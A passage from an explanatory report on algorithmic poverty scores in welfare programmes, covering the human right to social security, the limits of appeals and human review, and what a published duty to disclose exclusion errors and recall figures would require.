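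The ruling is important because the court examined the formula's quality as well as the letters' wording. A group case like this can expose errors that one person's appeal would not. But the people in the case were already in the programme, and the court had no reason to estimate how many others should have been in it.

### The right to social security

Article 9 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to social security. Countries that have joined the treaty must use the maximum of their available resources to achieve the rights it sets out over time. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

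The UN committee that monitors the treaty explained the right in its *General Comment No. 19* (2008). The committee accepts both universal benefits and benefits targeted at people in need, so a means test doesn't automatically violate the right. But the conditions for receiving a benefit must be reasonable, proportionate and transparent. The committee also calls on governments to monitor coverage with indicators that include everyone living in the country and give separate results for groups at risk of discrimination. An agency that followed this advice would have to include people who haven't applied in its monitoring, although the committee doesn't specifically ask for recall at a score's cut-off.

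UN experts have applied these principles to automated welfare. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, warned in 2019 of a "digital welfare dystopia" in which governments use technology to cut budgets and watch poor people. His successor, Olivier De Schutter, examined in a 2022 report why people do not receive benefits they are entitled to, including people who never claim.

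Human Rights Watch goes further and argues that Jordan and the World Bank should stop using algorithms to rank people for cash transfers, and wants universal benefits for children, older people and people with disabilities instead. The consultancy Development Pathways estimated that a modest version in Jordan would cost 280 million dinars ($395 million) in its first year, which is less than 1% of GDP, and slightly more than 2% of GDP by 2035. If Jordan can't afford this at once, Human Rights Watch accepts temporary limits, such as starting with younger children, as long as there is a timetable for including everyone.

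It also recommends that, while the score remains in use, Jordan's government publish all 57 indicators and their weights, and release a yearly audit that gives the rate of exclusion errors, their causes and what officials have done about them. Of all the proposals and rules described here, this comes closest to a direct duty to disclose exclusion error. But it isn't binding, and it doesn't specify the cut-off or ask for separate results by group.

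The World Bank also supports universal social protection as a long-term goal, but it defends targeting when money is short. In its handbook, Grosh and colleagues argue that a limited budget can do more for poor people if less of it goes to people who are better off. This is a strong argument when the budget really is fixed.

Human Rights Watch's main answer to the scarcity argument is that governments can change their budgets. That is partly a dispute about taxes and spending, which better error measurements can't settle. But a government that uses scarcity to justify a poverty score is claiming that the score directs help to the people who need it most. The government can't support that claim without measuring how many of those people the score misses.

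### Why appeals and human review miss people

Appeals can correct a mistake only if someone notices it and acts. Suppose a programme has 200 places for 200 poor households. Of those households, 60 never complete an application, 10 apply but have no score, 40 score above the cut-off and 90 get the benefit. The other 110 places go to households that are not poor.

If 10 of the 50 unsuccessful poor applicants appeal and win extra places, the programme reaches 100 poor households instead of 90. If all 50 do, it reaches 140. The remaining 60 households, 30% of the target group, still get nothing because they never completed an application.

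Real appeals systems are much less effective than that. Many Takaful applicants did not know about the helpline, and some Indonesians learned that they had lost their health insurance only when they needed treatment. People who are ill, cannot read the notice or have moved may be especially likely to miss a deadline, so the appeals an agency receives are a poor sample of its mistakes.

Human review has a similar limit because staff normally see only the cases that reach them. A caseworker can correct a record that wrongly lists a household as owning a car, but won't see a family that never applied. Even with a complete file, one official can't easily tell whether a family is poorer than hundreds of others competing for the same places. Staff may also lack the time or authority to overrule a score, and in Telangana overruling the system took more work than accepting its result.

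Under a fixed quota, a household that wins an appeal may take a place from another poor household. An agency can avoid this by reserving some places or money for appeals.

### What a disclosure duty would need

To show how many people it misses, an agency would have to publish its target group and quota along with its error rates. In the same example, the main entries could look like this. The ages of the data and model are invented:

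| What the agency publishes | Result |
|---|---|
| Target group | The poorest 200 of 1,000 households |
| Quota | 200 places |
| Recall among scored households | 69% (90 of 130) |
| Recall in the whole target group | 45% (90 of 200) |
| Precision | 45% (90 of 200 places) |
| Poor applicants without a score | 10, all ranked last |
| Age of the household data | 4 years |
| Age of the model | 2 years |

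If an agency published only the 69%, the programme would look much better than it is, because that figure leaves out people who have no score or never completed an application. Publishing both recall figures shows how much exclusion comes from the score and how much from other steps in the process.

The quota belongs in the list because it limits the recall the score can achieve. The agency could also publish the recall a lottery would achieve, which is 20% in this example. Readers could then see how much the score adds without mistaking the effect of a small budget for a flaw in the score.

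Counting people who never applied requires a survey of the whole population. Interviewers would measure living standards separately from the score and find out who receives the benefit, preferably by checking programme records. The US Department of Agriculture already estimates take-up of SNAP, and found that 88% of eligible people received it in fiscal year 2022. SNAP uses an ordinary means test rather than a poverty score, but the figure shows that a government can estimate how many eligible people don't take part.

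Measuring recall for separate groups requires a larger sample than measuring it overall. If a simple random survey includes 400 poor households and finds a recall of 45%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. If only 40 of those households are headed by widows, the margin for that group is about 15 points. The agency would have to interview extra households from small groups, or combine several years of data, to detect anything but a very large gap between groups.

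An agency may reasonably object that publishing the exact weights would help people cheat, since a family could hide an asset that counts against it. That concern does not justify withholding recall, precision or the age of the data, because nobody could use these to work out how to change a score.

Cost is a more serious objection for a small programme, but many governments already run household surveys and could add questions about benefits. In the Bangladesh simulation, the consumption survey used to train the scores cost less than 1% of the budget.
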